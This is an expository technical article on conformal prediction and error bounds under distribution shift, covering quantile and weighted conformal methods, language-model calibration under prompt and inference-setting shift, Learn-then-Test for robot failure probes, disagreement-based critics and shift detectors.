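Intervals based on absolute errors have the same width for every patient. With a variance head, the width can vary by patient, because the score becomes |y − μ(x)|/σ(x) and the interval becomes μ(x) ± qσ(x). If q is 2, a patient with a σ(x) of one day gets an interval of two days either way, and a patient with a σ(x) of four days gets eight. Only the relative sizes of the σ(x) affect the intervals, because if the head underestimates every σ(x) by half, all the scores double, q doubles, and the intervals stay the same.

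Romano, Patterson and Candès (2019), in *Conformalized Quantile Regression*, start from two quantile heads instead. If the heads output a lower quantile l(x) and an upper quantile u(x), the score is

max(l(x) − y, y − u(x)).

The score is the distance from y to the interval if y lies outside, and it is negative if y lies inside. For an interval from three to eight days, a stay of ten days has a score of 2, and a stay of seven days has a score of −1. The method then moves both ends of every interval outwards by q. If q is negative, the ends move inwards, which corrects heads whose intervals are too wide. The two heads can share most of the network's parameters, as in the paper's neural-network experiments.

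The choice of score can greatly affect the width of the intervals. Romano and colleagues fitted random forests to simulated data whose spread varied strongly with the input. All the methods reached about 91% coverage against a target of 90%, but the average interval length was 2.91 with absolute errors, 2.86 with a locally adaptive version of those errors, and 1.99 with quantiles. The quantile method also gave shorter intervals than its competitors across eleven real datasets. In *A comparison of some conformal quantile regression methods*, Sesia and Candès (2019) found that it typically gave tighter intervals than another method combining quantiles with conformal prediction.

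### What a bad head costs

The proof doesn't require μ(x) or σ(x) to be accurate. An inaccurate head widens the intervals but doesn't lower average coverage. For example, suppose the prediction errors are normally distributed, with a standard deviation of one day for the stable half of the patients and four days for the variable half. The table shows the results with a large calibration set and a coverage target of 90%.

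| Predicted σ(x), stable / variable patients | Width in days, stable / variable | Average width | Coverage, stable / variable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 / 4 (correct) | 3.3 / 13.2 | 8.2 | 90% / 90% |
| 1 / 1 (constant) | 10.3 / 10.3 | 10.3 | 100% / 80% |
| 4 / 1 (reversed) | 41.0 / 10.3 | 25.6 | 100% / 80% |

Average coverage is 90% in every row, but the reversed head produces intervals that are on average three times as wide as the correct head's, and it gives stable patients intervals of 41 days.

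### Coverage for each patient

The variable patients in the last two rows have only 80% coverage. Conformal prediction guarantees marginal coverage, which is an average over all patients. Doctors would prefer conditional coverage, which means 90% for patients with any given X-ray. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019) write in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* that exact conditional coverage cannot be guaranteed without assumptions about the distribution. According to *Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control* (2025), any method that guarantees it for every distribution of continuous inputs must output a trivial prediction set.

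The reason is that the calibration data contain no other patient with exactly the same X-ray. Suppose a method guaranteed 90% coverage for every X-ray and every population. For any X-ray x, there could be a second population identical to the first except that patients whose X-rays are extremely close to x stay for 1,000 days. If the region around x is small enough, a calibration set from the second population almost certainly contains none of these patients, so it looks just like one from the first. The method therefore outputs the same intervals for both populations. In the second population, the interval at x must contain 1,000 with probability at least 90%, so the same must be true in the first. This argument works for any other number of days, so the intervals must have infinite length on average.

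Coverage is possible for each of a few large groups. If the hospital has 99 calibration patients of each kind and the staff know which kind a new patient is, they can compute a separate q for each kind and get 90% coverage for both. The staff have to define the groups before looking at the calibration errors, and each group needs enough cases. They can define groups using information that φ(x) lacks, such as which scanner took the image. For finer groups, coverage depends on how accurate σ(x) or the quantile heads are.

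### When errors double and σ(x) does not

The guarantee fails if the new patients are not exchangeable with the calibration patients. Suppose errors at the first hospital are normally distributed with standard deviation σ(x), which gives a q of about 1.645. At the second hospital the errors are twice as large, but the variance head outputs the same σ(x) because φ(x) doesn't encode the difference. The interval now extends only 1.645/2 = 0.82 standard deviations on either side of the prediction, so coverage falls from 90% to 59%. More calibration patients from the first hospital wouldn't raise it.

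If σ(x) had doubled along with the errors, the scores would have had the same distribution at both hospitals, and coverage would have stayed at 90%. A head whose σ(x) scales with the errors under a shift can therefore preserve coverage even when the inputs look very different.

Tibshirani and colleagues measured a smaller loss of coverage on 1,503 recordings of noise from aircraft wing sections in an air stream. They fitted a linear regression, calibrated it for 90% coverage, and repeated this for 5,000 random splits of the data. Average coverage was 90.2% on ordinary test data. When they resampled the test data to shift two of the five input variables, average coverage fell to 82.2%.

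### Weighting by density ratios

They also proposed a correction for covariate shift, where p(x) changes but p(y|x) doesn't. The correction uses the density ratio

w(x) = p_new(x)/p_old(x),

which is large for inputs that are more common in the new setting. For a new input x, calibration case i gets the weight

w(x_i) / (Σ_j w(x_j) + w(x)).

The remaining weight, w(x)/(Σ_j w(x_j) + w(x)), goes to the new case. Its score is unknown, so the method treats it as infinite. The threshold q is the smallest score at which the accumulated weight reaches 90%. If all the ratios are 1 and there are 99 calibration cases, each case has a weight of 0.01, and q is again the 90th smallest score.

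Suppose 90 of 100 calibration patients are stable and ten are variable, while the second hospital has equal numbers of each. The density ratio is 0.5/0.9 = 0.56 for stable patients and 0.5/0.1 = 5 for variable ones, so the ten variable patients carry half the total weight. The threshold then depends heavily on ten errors. A common formula for the effective sample size,

(Σ_i w(x_i))² / Σ_i w(x_i)²,

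gives 36 for this example instead of 100. If a new patient belongs to a third kind that was very rare at the first hospital and has a ratio above 11.1, more than 10% of the weight lies at infinity. The interval is then infinite, because the calibration set contains too little information about such patients.

With the true weights, average coverage on the shifted noise data rose to 90.8%. Coverage varied more between splits than it did without a shift, as expected from the smaller effective sample size. Tibshirani and colleagues knew the weights because they had created the shift, but a hospital would have to estimate them.

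Estimating the density ratio requires only unlabelled inputs, which developers use to train a classifier to distinguish old inputs from new ones. If the two samples are equally large and the classifier gives an input a probability of 0.8 of being new, the input's estimated density ratio is 0.8/0.2 = 4. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) lists several results that guarantee approximate coverage when the weights are only approximately right. It also describes a version of the method for label shift. Developers can instead fix the weights in advance, for example by giving recent cases more weight. *JAWS* (2022) points out that fixed weights can handle unknown kinds of shift, but that the guaranteed coverage is then usually below the target.

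Developers often train the classifier on a learned representation φ(x), because raw images or texts have too many dimensions. If φ maps X-rays from an unfamiliar scanner to the same vectors as familiar ones, the classifier can't tell them apart. All the estimated ratios are then 1, and weighting changes nothing, even if the network makes larger errors on the unfamiliar images. The same vector now goes with different outcomes, so the shift is a concept shift in terms of φ(x), even if it is a covariate shift in terms of x, and no weights based on φ(x) can correct it.

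### Weights for language-model prompts

*Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) adapts the weighted method to prompts. A separate sentence-embedding model turns each prompt into a vector of 384 numbers, and a classifier estimates the density ratios from these vectors. The ratio for a new prompt, w(x), can still be so large that the output set must contain every possible answer. Lin and colleagues therefore replace w(x) with λ, the largest ratio among the calibration prompts. In the hospital example λ would be 5, so 5/105 of the weight would lie at infinity, and q would have to cover 94.5% of the calibration weight instead of 90%.

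The method loses its exact guarantee because of this substitution and the estimated ratios. Lin and colleagues prove that coverage is at least 90% minus a weighted average of the differences between the score distributions of the calibration cases and the new case. The bound is useful if prompts with similar embeddings have similar score distributions, but checking this requires labels from the new domain.

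The tests used multiple-choice questions in 17 subjects from the MMLU benchmark and 16 open models, such as Llama 2 and Mistral-7B. Calibrating on one subject and testing on another gives 272 ordered pairs of subjects. With ordinary conformal prediction, every model had pairs with coverage well below 90%, and several models had median coverage below 90%. The new method raised median coverage for every model and made very low coverage rarer, but it modestly increased the size of the answer sets.

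It is unclear how much of the improvement comes from giving relevant questions more weight. If the weights are unequal, the method puts more weight at infinity than ordinary conformal prediction does, which tends to enlarge the sets even if the large weights go to irrelevant questions. Coverage tended to fall when Lin and colleagues reduced λ. They argue that the method adapts to the shift, because coverage improved most for pairs where ordinary conformal prediction had failed badly. But giving ordinary conformal prediction a higher coverage target would also help those pairs most, since coverage that is already close to 100% has little room to rise. Comparing the two methods at the same average set size would be a better test.

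### Changing only the inference settings

Scores can shift even if the questions and the trained model stay the same. Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026), in *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, tested eight small language models on four benchmarks with a fixed list of possible answers. They combined three number formats for the weights (16, 8 and 4 bits) with four temperatures (0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2), giving 12 configurations. Operators often change these settings to save memory or adjust a model's behaviour.

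The table shows average coverage across the eight models when the deployed model uses 4-bit weights and a temperature of 0.5. The target is 90%.

| Benchmark | Calibrated with the same settings | Average over the 11 other settings | Worst other setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (difficult questions) | 90.2% | 63.9% | 50.8% |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 91.2% | 82.7% | 78.9% |
| DBpedia-14 (sorting texts into 14 topics) | 90.1% | 86.3% | 82.7% |

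On the fourth benchmark, MobileActions, average coverage stayed within a few points of the target, but coverage in the worst setting was still too low for six of the eight models.

Coverage on MMLU-Pro is probably low because lower temperatures reduce the probabilities of answers other than the highest-scoring one. Suppose the correct answer's score is 2 points below that of the only other plausible answer. Its probability is 0.27 at a temperature of 2, but 0.02 at a temperature of 0.5. If the rule calibrated at the higher temperature includes every answer with a probability of at least 0.2, the set would contain the correct answer at a temperature of 2 but not at 0.5.

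Raising the temperature can also lower coverage. On an easy task, the correct answer usually has a probability close to 1, so the rule might require at least 0.9. A higher temperature can then push the correct answer below that threshold. This may be why coverage on DBpedia-14 varied so much. When Doula and Mühlhäuser kept 4-bit weights and averaged over all four deployment temperatures, coverage with the worst calibration setting ranged from 22% to 89% across models.

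They conclude that temperature and number format can each cause the problem alone. Their main comparisons don't establish this for the number format, because the averages always include calibration at all four temperatures. In the table above, nine of the 11 other settings have a different temperature, so temperature may account for most of the drop.

The audit used the models' answer probabilities. Temperature would not affect an auxiliary head that takes the activations for a fixed text, because it is applied only after the last layer, but a new number format would change the head's input. The simplest remedy is to calibrate with the settings the deployed model will use. If those may vary, developers can compute q separately for each configuration and use the largest value, which guarantees the target coverage for every configuration they calibrated. In the tests, using the largest q restored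 coverage in nearly all cases but gave larger answer sets.

### Learn-then-Test

A developer who sets an alarm threshold once may want a stronger guarantee than one that holds only on average over possible calibration sets, and to limit several kinds of error at once. *Learn then Test* (2021) introduced a method for both. The same guarantee can apply to any measurable loss, including the share of missed outcomes. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) explains that it holds however bad the underlying model is.

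The method chooses a threshold through a series of statistical tests. Suppose a robot's failure alarm should go off in at most 10% of successful runs. If a threshold's false-alarm rate were above 10%, the probability of no false alarms in 22 successful calibration runs would be at most 0.9²², or about 0.098. A developer who sees no false alarms in 22 such runs can therefore accept the threshold with a risk of less than 10% that it breaks the limit.

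Trying many thresholds makes it more likely that a bad one passes by luck, so the tests have to be stricter. Testing the thresholds in a fixed order and stopping at the first failure avoids the need for stricter tests. Developers who start from 40 different places in the list can divide the 10% risk among them, which leaves 0.25% for each. A threshold with no false alarms then needs 57 successful runs to pass, instead of 22.

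To limit missed failures as well, the developer runs a second test on the failed calibration runs and accepts only thresholds that pass both tests. If none do, the method abstains. With at least 90% probability, every accepted threshold meets both limits for new runs exchangeable with the calibration runs. The developer can then choose the accepted threshold that detects the most failures.

### Failure probes for robots

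Vision-language-action models turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. They often fail on tasks they weren't trained on, so researchers have trained probes to warn of failures early. *SAFE* (2025) presents a probe that computes a failure score from a model's last-layer features at each step. Averaged over four combinations of model and simulated benchmark, one version of the probe had an AUROC of 0.81 on tasks it was trained on and 0.78 on unseen tasks. The AUROC of a score based on Mahalanobis distance fell from 0.80 to 0.67.

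*SAFE* sets the alarm threshold with a form of conformal prediction, calibrated on successful runs. The probe's score on a new successful run then stays below the threshold from start to finish with a chosen probability. This guarantee limits only false alarms, so a probe that never raised an alarm would also satisfy it.

*Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models via Calibrated Latent Probing* (Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses Learn-then-Test to limit both kinds of error. Its probe, VLA-TuG, summarises the activations up to the current step in one vector, which three heads share. One estimates whether the run will fail, another predicts the kind of failure, and the third learns to match a description of the robot's current action. The researchers trained the failure score only on steps up to the moment the failure became apparent. On their main simulated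 benchmark, LIBERO-X, other ways of labelling the steps reduced early detection by 24% to 50% on average. The third head didn't consistently improve detection.

The probe was trained and calibrated 14 times on LIBERO-X, with different tasks held out. The limits on the false-alarm rate ranged from 10% to 50%, each with a minimum for early detection, which is the share of failures that trigger an alarm before or at the moment of failure. At the 10% limit, Learn-then-Test abstained in all 14 runs, which is understandable because each calibration set contained only 66 to 90 successful episodes. To pass the test, a threshold could raise no false alarms on 66 episodes and at most one on 90. At the other limits, the method found a threshold in seven to ten runs.

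On new episodes of tasks from the calibration set, both limits held in every run with a threshold. On unseen tasks, the false-alarm limit held in 40% to 86% of those runs and the detection limit in 57% to 90%. Episodes of unseen tasks aren't exchangeable with the calibration episodes, so these percentages are only empirical results. They are also imprecise because some of the 14 runs shared unseen tasks.

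The paper compares this with a conformal threshold calibrated on the highest score in each successful episode. At false-alarm limits of 15% and above, that threshold met the limit on unseen tasks in at most 21% of runs. The comparison favours Learn-then-Test because it leaves out the runs in which Learn-then-Test abstained, and because it judges the conformal threshold run by run, although conformal prediction guarantees the limit only on average. The table shows that much of the difference comes from how strict the thresholds are.

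| Method and false-alarm limit | Runs with a threshold | False alarms, seen / unseen tasks | Early detection, seen / unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learn-then-Test, 20% | 7 of 14 | 10.4% / 15.5% | 58.1% / 37.0% |
| Conformal, 20% | 14 of 14 | 19.2% / 37.2% | 72.9% / 61.8% |
| Conformal, 10% | 14 of 14 | 9.3% / 15.6% | 53.4% / 35.3% |

To keep the false-alarm rate below 20% with high confidence, Learn-then-Test picks thresholds where the rate is about 10%, and this margin absorbs part of the shift. A conformal threshold with a limit of 10% gives almost the same results on unseen tasks. The main practical advantages of Learn-then-Test are that it also guarantees a detection rate and abstains when the probe or the calibration data aren't good enough.

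With limits on both error rates, Podolinsky and colleagues can also bound the probability that an alarm is right. If a share π of runs fail, at least a share β of failures trigger an early alarm, and at most a share α of successful runs trigger one, this probability is at least

πβ / (πβ + (1 − π)α).

About 58% of the LIBERO-X episodes were failures. At that rate, a β of 35% and an α of 20% guarantee that an alarm is right at least 71% of the time. If only 10% of runs failed, the guaranteed minimum would drop to 16%, so an operator also needs to know how often the robot fails.

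Calibration data are scarcer for real robots. In the experiments with a real robot arm, each calibration set contained only 12 to 14 successful runs. With so few runs, Learn-then-Test could not certify any pair of limits in at least half of the trials.

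## Bounding error under shift with a head trained to disagree

Conformal guarantees need labelled cases from the setting where people use the network, or an assumption about how that setting differs. A hospital that has just adopted the pneumonia network may have thousands of X-rays but no confirmed diagnoses, so it can't determine the network's error rate. But under one extra assumption, a second head trained to disagree with the network gives an upper limit on that rate.

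### Two worlds with the same images

Suppose that at the first hospital every image of a patient with pneumonia shows both a shadow on the lung and a metal marker in the corner, and no image of a healthy patient shows either. A network trained there could rely on the shadow or the marker. At the second hospital, half the images have only the shadow and half have only the marker. A network that relies on the shadow would always be right there if the patients with the shadow are the ones with pneumonia, and always wrong if the patients with the marker are.

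The labelled old images and the unlabelled new ones are identical in both worlds, so any method gives the same estimate in both. That estimate must be wrong by at least 50 percentage points in one of them. *Beyond Discrepancy* (2024) gives a similar example with two features, where only the labelling of the new data determines which feature to keep. Collecting more images doesn't help, because they describe the new inputs more precisely but don't show how those inputs get their labels, as *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) explains. The data also doesn't contain doctors' knowledge that markers don't cause pneumonia.

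In *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) prove more generally that, even with perfect knowledge of the old data and the new inputs, the accuracy of an arbitrary classifier can be determined only if the assumptions about the shift determine p(y|x) in the new data. Assuming covariate shift is enough if every kind of new input also occurs in the old data, and so is assuming label shift, but the two assumptions lead to different answers.

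For example, suppose 10% of patients at the first hospital have pneumonia. A shadow appears in 80% of those patients and in 10% of healthy ones, and the network flags every shadow, so its error is 11%. At the second hospital, 45% of images have a shadow. Under label shift, half the patients there must have pneumonia, and the error is 15%. Under covariate shift, 47% of patients with a shadow have pneumonia, as at the first hospital, and the error is 25%. The images alone don't show whether the error is 15% or 25%.

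### The critic and its bound

In *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, Rosenfeld and Garg (2023) make a different kind of assumption. Let ε_old(h, h′) be the share of old cases to which two classifiers h and h′ give different classes, and ε_new(h, h′) the share of new cases. The disagreement discrepancy is

Δ(h, h′) = ε_new(h, h′) − ε_old(h, h′).

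Let y* be the function that gives every input its correct class. The error of h is its disagreement with y*, so

ε_new(h) = ε_old(h) + Δ(h, y*).

This lemma only restates the definitions, and Δ(h, y*) is unknown because the new data has no labels. Rosenfeld and Garg replace y* with a critic, a second linear head on the same frozen representation or on the class scores h computes from it. They train the critic to agree with h on old data and disagree with it on new data. With two classes, this is ordinary classification where old examples keep the label h gave them and new examples get the opposite one. They train critics with several starting points and settings and keep the one with the largest discrepancy on held-out data.

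The assumption is that the critic h′ reaches at least the discrepancy of the true labels:

Δ(h, y*) ≤ Δ(h, h′).

It follows that, with probability at least 1 − δ over the samples,

ε_new(h) ≤ ε_old(h) + Δ(h, h′) + √((n_old + 4n_new) · log(1/δ) / (2 · n_old · n_new)),

where the first two terms on the right are measured on n_old labelled old cases and n_new unlabelled new ones. The last term covers sampling error.

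Suppose the network's error is 5% on old data, and the critic disagrees with it on 3% of old cases and 25% of new ones. The discrepancy is the difference, 0.22. With 10,000 old and 10,000 new cases and δ = 0.01, the sampling term is 0.034, so the bound on the error on new data is 0.05 + 0.22 + 0.034, or about 30%. With 68 new cases, the size of the smallest test sets in the paper, the sampling term alone would be about 19 percentage points.

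The critic doesn't have to resemble the true labels. It can disagree with the network on images the network classified correctly, as long as it disagrees often enough. Rosenfeld and Garg argue that it is reasonable to expect enough disagreement, because the critic is trained to make this particular network look bad and the true labels were not chosen for that purpose. They note that if the true labels were always the worst case, networks would have 0% accuracy after a shift.

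Older bounds are much looser because they cover every classifier in a class. Some depend on how well a classifier can tell old inputs from new ones, so they allow an error of 100% whenever a simple rule separates the two hospitals' images. The critic's bound gets that high only if a critic can disagree with the network on nearly all new images while still agreeing with it on the old ones.

### Eleven benchmarks and one type of failure

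Rosenfeld and Garg tested the bound on 11 image benchmarks. The shifts included new hospitals, later satellite photographs, unfamiliar subtypes of a class, and drawings instead of photographs. With δ = 0.01 and a critic on the class scores, the bound held in 98.9% of cases for networks with ordinary training, about what δ allows. When it failed, it was too low by only 0.1 percentage points on average. The bound differed from the true error by 15 points on average and was nearly always too high. A critic on the full representation gave a bound that always held but was 28 points too high.

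Nearly all the violations came from networks with domain-adversarial training. This method trains the backbone so that a second network can't distinguish old inputs from new ones using φ(x), in the hope that the task head will work equally well on both. For these networks, the bound from the class scores held in only 75% of cases, and when it failed, it was too low by 5.3 points on average.

Rosenfeld and Garg had expected this. A critic can also be used to detect new inputs, by labeling an input "new" whenever the critic disagrees with h. The critic in the example above would be right on 97% of old cases and 25% of new ones, which is 61% on average. For a critic with discrepancy Δ, this average is (1 + Δ)/2. If no function of φ(x) can do better than 50%, no critic on φ(x) can have a discrepancy above zero. Domain-adversarial training therefore lowers the bound whether or not it reduces the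 error.

### If the labels depend on what the representation dropped

The same thing can happen without adversarial training. Suppose feature collapse gives the new scanner's images the same distribution of φ(x) as the old scanner's, but the network is wrong on 40% of the new images. Every critic on φ(x) then disagrees with the network equally often on old and new data, so the discrepancy is zero apart from sampling noise. The bound is about 8%. The true labels have a discrepancy of 0.35, so the assumption is false. Training the critic better wouldn't help.

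A milder version of this appeared when Rosenfeld and Garg gave the critic only a few of the representation's main directions of variation. With fewer directions, the bound became tighter and eventually invalid for many shifts. A critic with too few directions also took much longer to learn to agree with h on old data, which is a partial warning sign. That sign comes from comparing critics that receive different amounts of information from the same φ(x), so it can't detect information missing from φ(x) itself.

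The assumption can also fail because the correct answers change. Rosenfeld and Garg assume one labelling function for old and new data. Mishra and Liu (2025), in *ODD*, drop this assumption and add to the bound a term λ, the lowest sum of old and new error that any classifier in the class can achieve. If the second hospital's radiologists label 20% of otherwise identical images differently, every classifier is wrong about those images at one hospital or the other. λ is then at least 0.2, and the bound of 30% rises to at least 50%. Since λ depends on the new labels, Mishra and Liu set it to zero in practice.

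This term is unavoidable in the worst case, as Stavropoulos (2026), in *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift*, points out. He does show how to remove a different term, the network's error on old data, by changing how the network is trained. The goal is a classifier h whose disagreement with every f in a class, measured on new data, is at most the error of f on old data. For any such f,

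ε_new(h) ≤ ε_new(h, f) + ε_new(f) ≤ ε_old(f) + ε_new(f),

and for the best f the right-hand side is λ. Training can aim for this without new labels, but the limit it gives is still unknown until someone collects them.

Once the new data is labeled, one can also check the critic's assumption. In the example with 10,000 cases of each kind, a measured error of at most 19.6% on the new data would confirm it, with a one-in-a-million chance of a false confirmation. Rosenfeld and Garg applied this check to the networks without adversarial training, on shifts with at least 500 new cases. It confirmed the assumption 55.7% of the time with the full representation and 25.7% of the time with the class scores, and was otherwise inconclusive. These results justify some confidence in the assumption for similar shifts, but they can't establish it for a hospital that has no labels yet.

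### Why a weak critic makes the bound falsely tight

Even when a strong enough critic exists, training may not find it. Suppose the network's true error at the new hospital is 25% and the best critic has a discrepancy of 0.22, but training finds one with a discrepancy of only 0.10. The bound drops from 30% to 18%, which looks more informative but is wrong because the true error is higher. Poor training of the critic therefore makes the results look better, whereas poor training makes most models' results look worse.

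Disagreement is a yes-or-no quantity, so gradient descent needs a smooth substitute. Marchant, Cullen and colleagues (2025) call a substitute consistent if minimising it also maximises the true discrepancy, given unlimited data and a critic of any form. In *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates*, they prove that earlier training losses, including Rosenfeld and Garg's, are inconsistent whenever there are more than two classes.

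The reason is an imbalance between its agreement and disagreement losses. The best critic disagrees with h wherever new inputs are denser than old ones. With ten classes and a critic that scores them all equally, the agreement loss pushes the score of h's class up with a strength of 0.9 times the old density, while the disagreement loss pushes it down with 0.5 times the new density. The net push is upward if the old density is more than 0.5/0.9, or 56%, of the new one. So wherever the old density is between 56% and 100% of the new one, the trained critic agrees with h when it should disagree.

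Marchant and colleagues propose a new disagreement loss, −log(1 − p), where p is the probability that the critic gives to h's class. They claim to prove that it is consistent for any number of classes, but this appears to be wrong under their standard rule, in which the critic's answer is its highest-scoring class. Suppose there are three classes and, at some point, the old density is 90% of the new one. The total loss there is lowest at p = 0.9/1.9 = 0.47, no matter how the remaining 0.53 is divided between the other two classes. If each gets about 0.26, h's class still has the highest score, so the critic agrees with h where it should disagree.

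The new loss still worked better in practice. Critics trained with it reached the larger discrepancy in almost 80% of 130 combinations of shift and network. When Marchant and colleagues altered half the new images to break the bound, these critics reached the largest discrepancy every time. But with both losses, the bound failed more often than its guarantee allows when δ was small. Rosenfeld and Garg had reported no such excess, perhaps because they left domain-adversarial networks out of that check. A developer can train critics with both losses, keep the one with the larger discrepancy, and measure its discrepancy on separate data, since a larger discrepancy can only make the bound safer.

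Mishra and Liu instead weaken the critic. They argue that its training goals conflict where old and new inputs overlap, which makes it more pessimistic than necessary. Their method trains a classifier to tell old inputs from new ones and gives less weight to disagreement on new inputs that resemble old ones. With critics on the class scores of ordinary networks, the average gap between bound and true accuracy fell from 15.3 to 11.9 points. But the share of valid bounds also fell, from 98.9% to 93.4%, which is a failure rate of 6.6% when δ allowed 1%. Mishra and Liu still describe the bound as reliable. Weakening the critic would be expected to cause more failures.

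### Estimates from agreement and confidence

Many developers would prefer a good estimate to a bound that is 15 points too high. One way to get an estimate is to measure agreement between ordinary networks, not trained to disagree. In *Agreement-on-the-Line*, Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022) compared hundreds of independently trained networks on more than 20 shifts. For many shifts, a network's accuracy on new data is almost a linear function of its accuracy on old data, after a transformation that stretches values near 0% and 100%. In those cases, they found that the agreement between pairs of networks follows nearly the same line. Measuring agreement requires no labels, so developers can fit the line to agreement and use it to predict accuracy.

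For CIFAR-10.1, a newly collected test set with the same ten classes as CIFAR-10, the agreement line has a slope of 0.857 and an intercept of −0.205. For a network with 95% accuracy on the old test set, this line predicts 88.6% on the new one, and the line fitted to true accuracies gives 87.9%. On shifts where the relationship held, the predictions were off by at most 2 percentage points on average.

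The method is likely to fail when agreement between the networks doesn't follow a line. On Camelyon17, a set of tissue images from several hospitals, neither accuracy nor agreement did. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) lists SearchQA, a question-answering dataset, as another case where accuracy doesn't follow a line. The method can still fail when agreement follows a clear line, because the networks can all make the same mistakes. Baek and colleagues used separately trained networks, at least 150 for most of the shifts they highlight, so the result may not carry over to heads on one backbone.

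Other estimates need only one network. Garg and colleagues set a confidence threshold so that the share of old cases below it equals the network's error rate on old data. They then estimate the error rate on new data as the share of new cases below that threshold. For example, if the error rate on old data is 5% and 5% of old cases have a confidence below 0.7, the threshold is 0.7. If 12% of new cases fall below it, the estimated error rate is 12%. The estimate doesn't count confident mistakes like Carla's.

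Rosenfeld and Garg used networks without domain-adversarial training to compare such estimates with their bound. The table shows how far each method's accuracy figure was from the true accuracy and how often it was too high. The adjusted version of thresholded confidence subtracts a fixed margin, fitted on the other datasets so that 95% of estimates would not exceed the true accuracy.

| Method | Average gap (points) | Accuracy not overestimated | Average overestimate where there was one (points) |
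|---|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 10.6 | 12% | 11.8 |
| Thresholded confidence | 6.7 | 30% | 8.4 |
| Thresholded confidence, adjusted | 15.0 | 94% | 8.8 |
| Critic, without the sampling term | 8.3 | 76% | 7.2 |
| Critic, full bound | 15.0 | 98.9% | 0.1 |

Thresholded confidence was the most accurate method on average, but it was too optimistic for 70% of the shifts, and its overestimates grew as true accuracy fell. Much of the critic's safety advantage comes from pessimism, since the adjusted confidence estimate, which has the same average gap, is nearly as safe. But the adjusted estimate fails differently from the critic. When it was too optimistic, it was off by almost nine points, and more data wouldn't have fixed that.

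Rosenfeld and Garg extend their criticism to estimates based on agreement between networks, but they tested only estimates based on confidence. So their results don't show how optimistic agreement-based estimates are under large shifts.

### Alarms for harmful shift

A hospital may only want to know whether a shift has made the network worse. Tests that compare distributions of images also raise an alarm when the network still performs well, as it does on Ben's X-ray. Detectron, which Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan introduced in 2023, avoids some of these false alarms. It trains critics to stay accurate on old data while disagreeing with the network on a batch of new inputs. If they disagree significantly more often than they do on held-out old data, the test reports a harmful shift. The idea is that the old labels constrain the critics' answers on familiar inputs but not on unfamiliar ones.

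Such tests can work with very few cases. Marchant and colleagues ran Detectron on heart disease records with five levels of severity. With 10 new patients per batch, the AUROC for detecting the shift was 0.82 with the original loss and 0.91 with their own loss. With 50 patients, it was above 0.99 with both losses.

Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust a PFN*, adapted the idea to pretrained models for tables, which read labelled rows as part of their input and predict the labels of new rows without further training. Their test, CALD, briefly trains only the model's head (the decoder) to predict the correct labels of a small set of old cases, called anchors, while contradicting the model's original predictions on a new batch. The loss on the anchors stays high if the batch is familiar, because the two goals conflict, and falls if the batch is unfamiliar, because the head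 can achieve both. CALD raises an alarm if the loss is lower than in 95% of trial runs with familiar batches. With 50 trial runs, the probability of a false alarm on a familiar batch is at most 0.05 + 1/51, or about 7%.

Nguyen and colleagues tested CALD with two models, TabPFN and TabICL, on 14 datasets. They counted a shift as harmful if it lowered accuracy by more than 4.8 points. With the better model for each dataset, CALD detected at least 99% of harmful batches on six of seven datasets and 71% on the seventh. For four of the seven datasets with harmless shifts, it raised no alarm at least 92% of the time, but it raised false alarms on at least 98% of batches of bank marketing data and 92% of batches of diabetes records.

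Nguyen and colleagues conclude that no other method matches this trade-off, but the advantage over a simple confidence score is modest. Averaged over the datasets, CALD with TabICL detected 95% of harmful batches and raised no alarm on 57% of harmless ones. An alarm based on the highest class probability also detected 95% of harmful batches, but raised no alarm on only 45% of harmless ones. CALD with TabPFN detected only 77% and raised no alarm on 47%. The learning rate for these results was chosen using data known to be shifted, and the limit on false alarms doesn't cover that choice. Nguyen and colleagues report that a fixed learning rate gave similar average detection.

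They also explain why the false alarms are hard to eliminate. A shift lowers accuracy only if it moves cases into the region where the model makes mistakes, but the loss on the anchors responds to changes anywhere in the representation. In a simulation, a small harmless shift caused few alarms, while larger ones set them off.

Some harmful shifts are outside the test's scope. Nguyen and colleagues list pure label shift, concept shift, inputs from new classes, adversarial inputs and engineering errors. Under concept shift with unchanged images, for example, the test flags at most about 7% of batches, however many diagnoses the network gets wrong.
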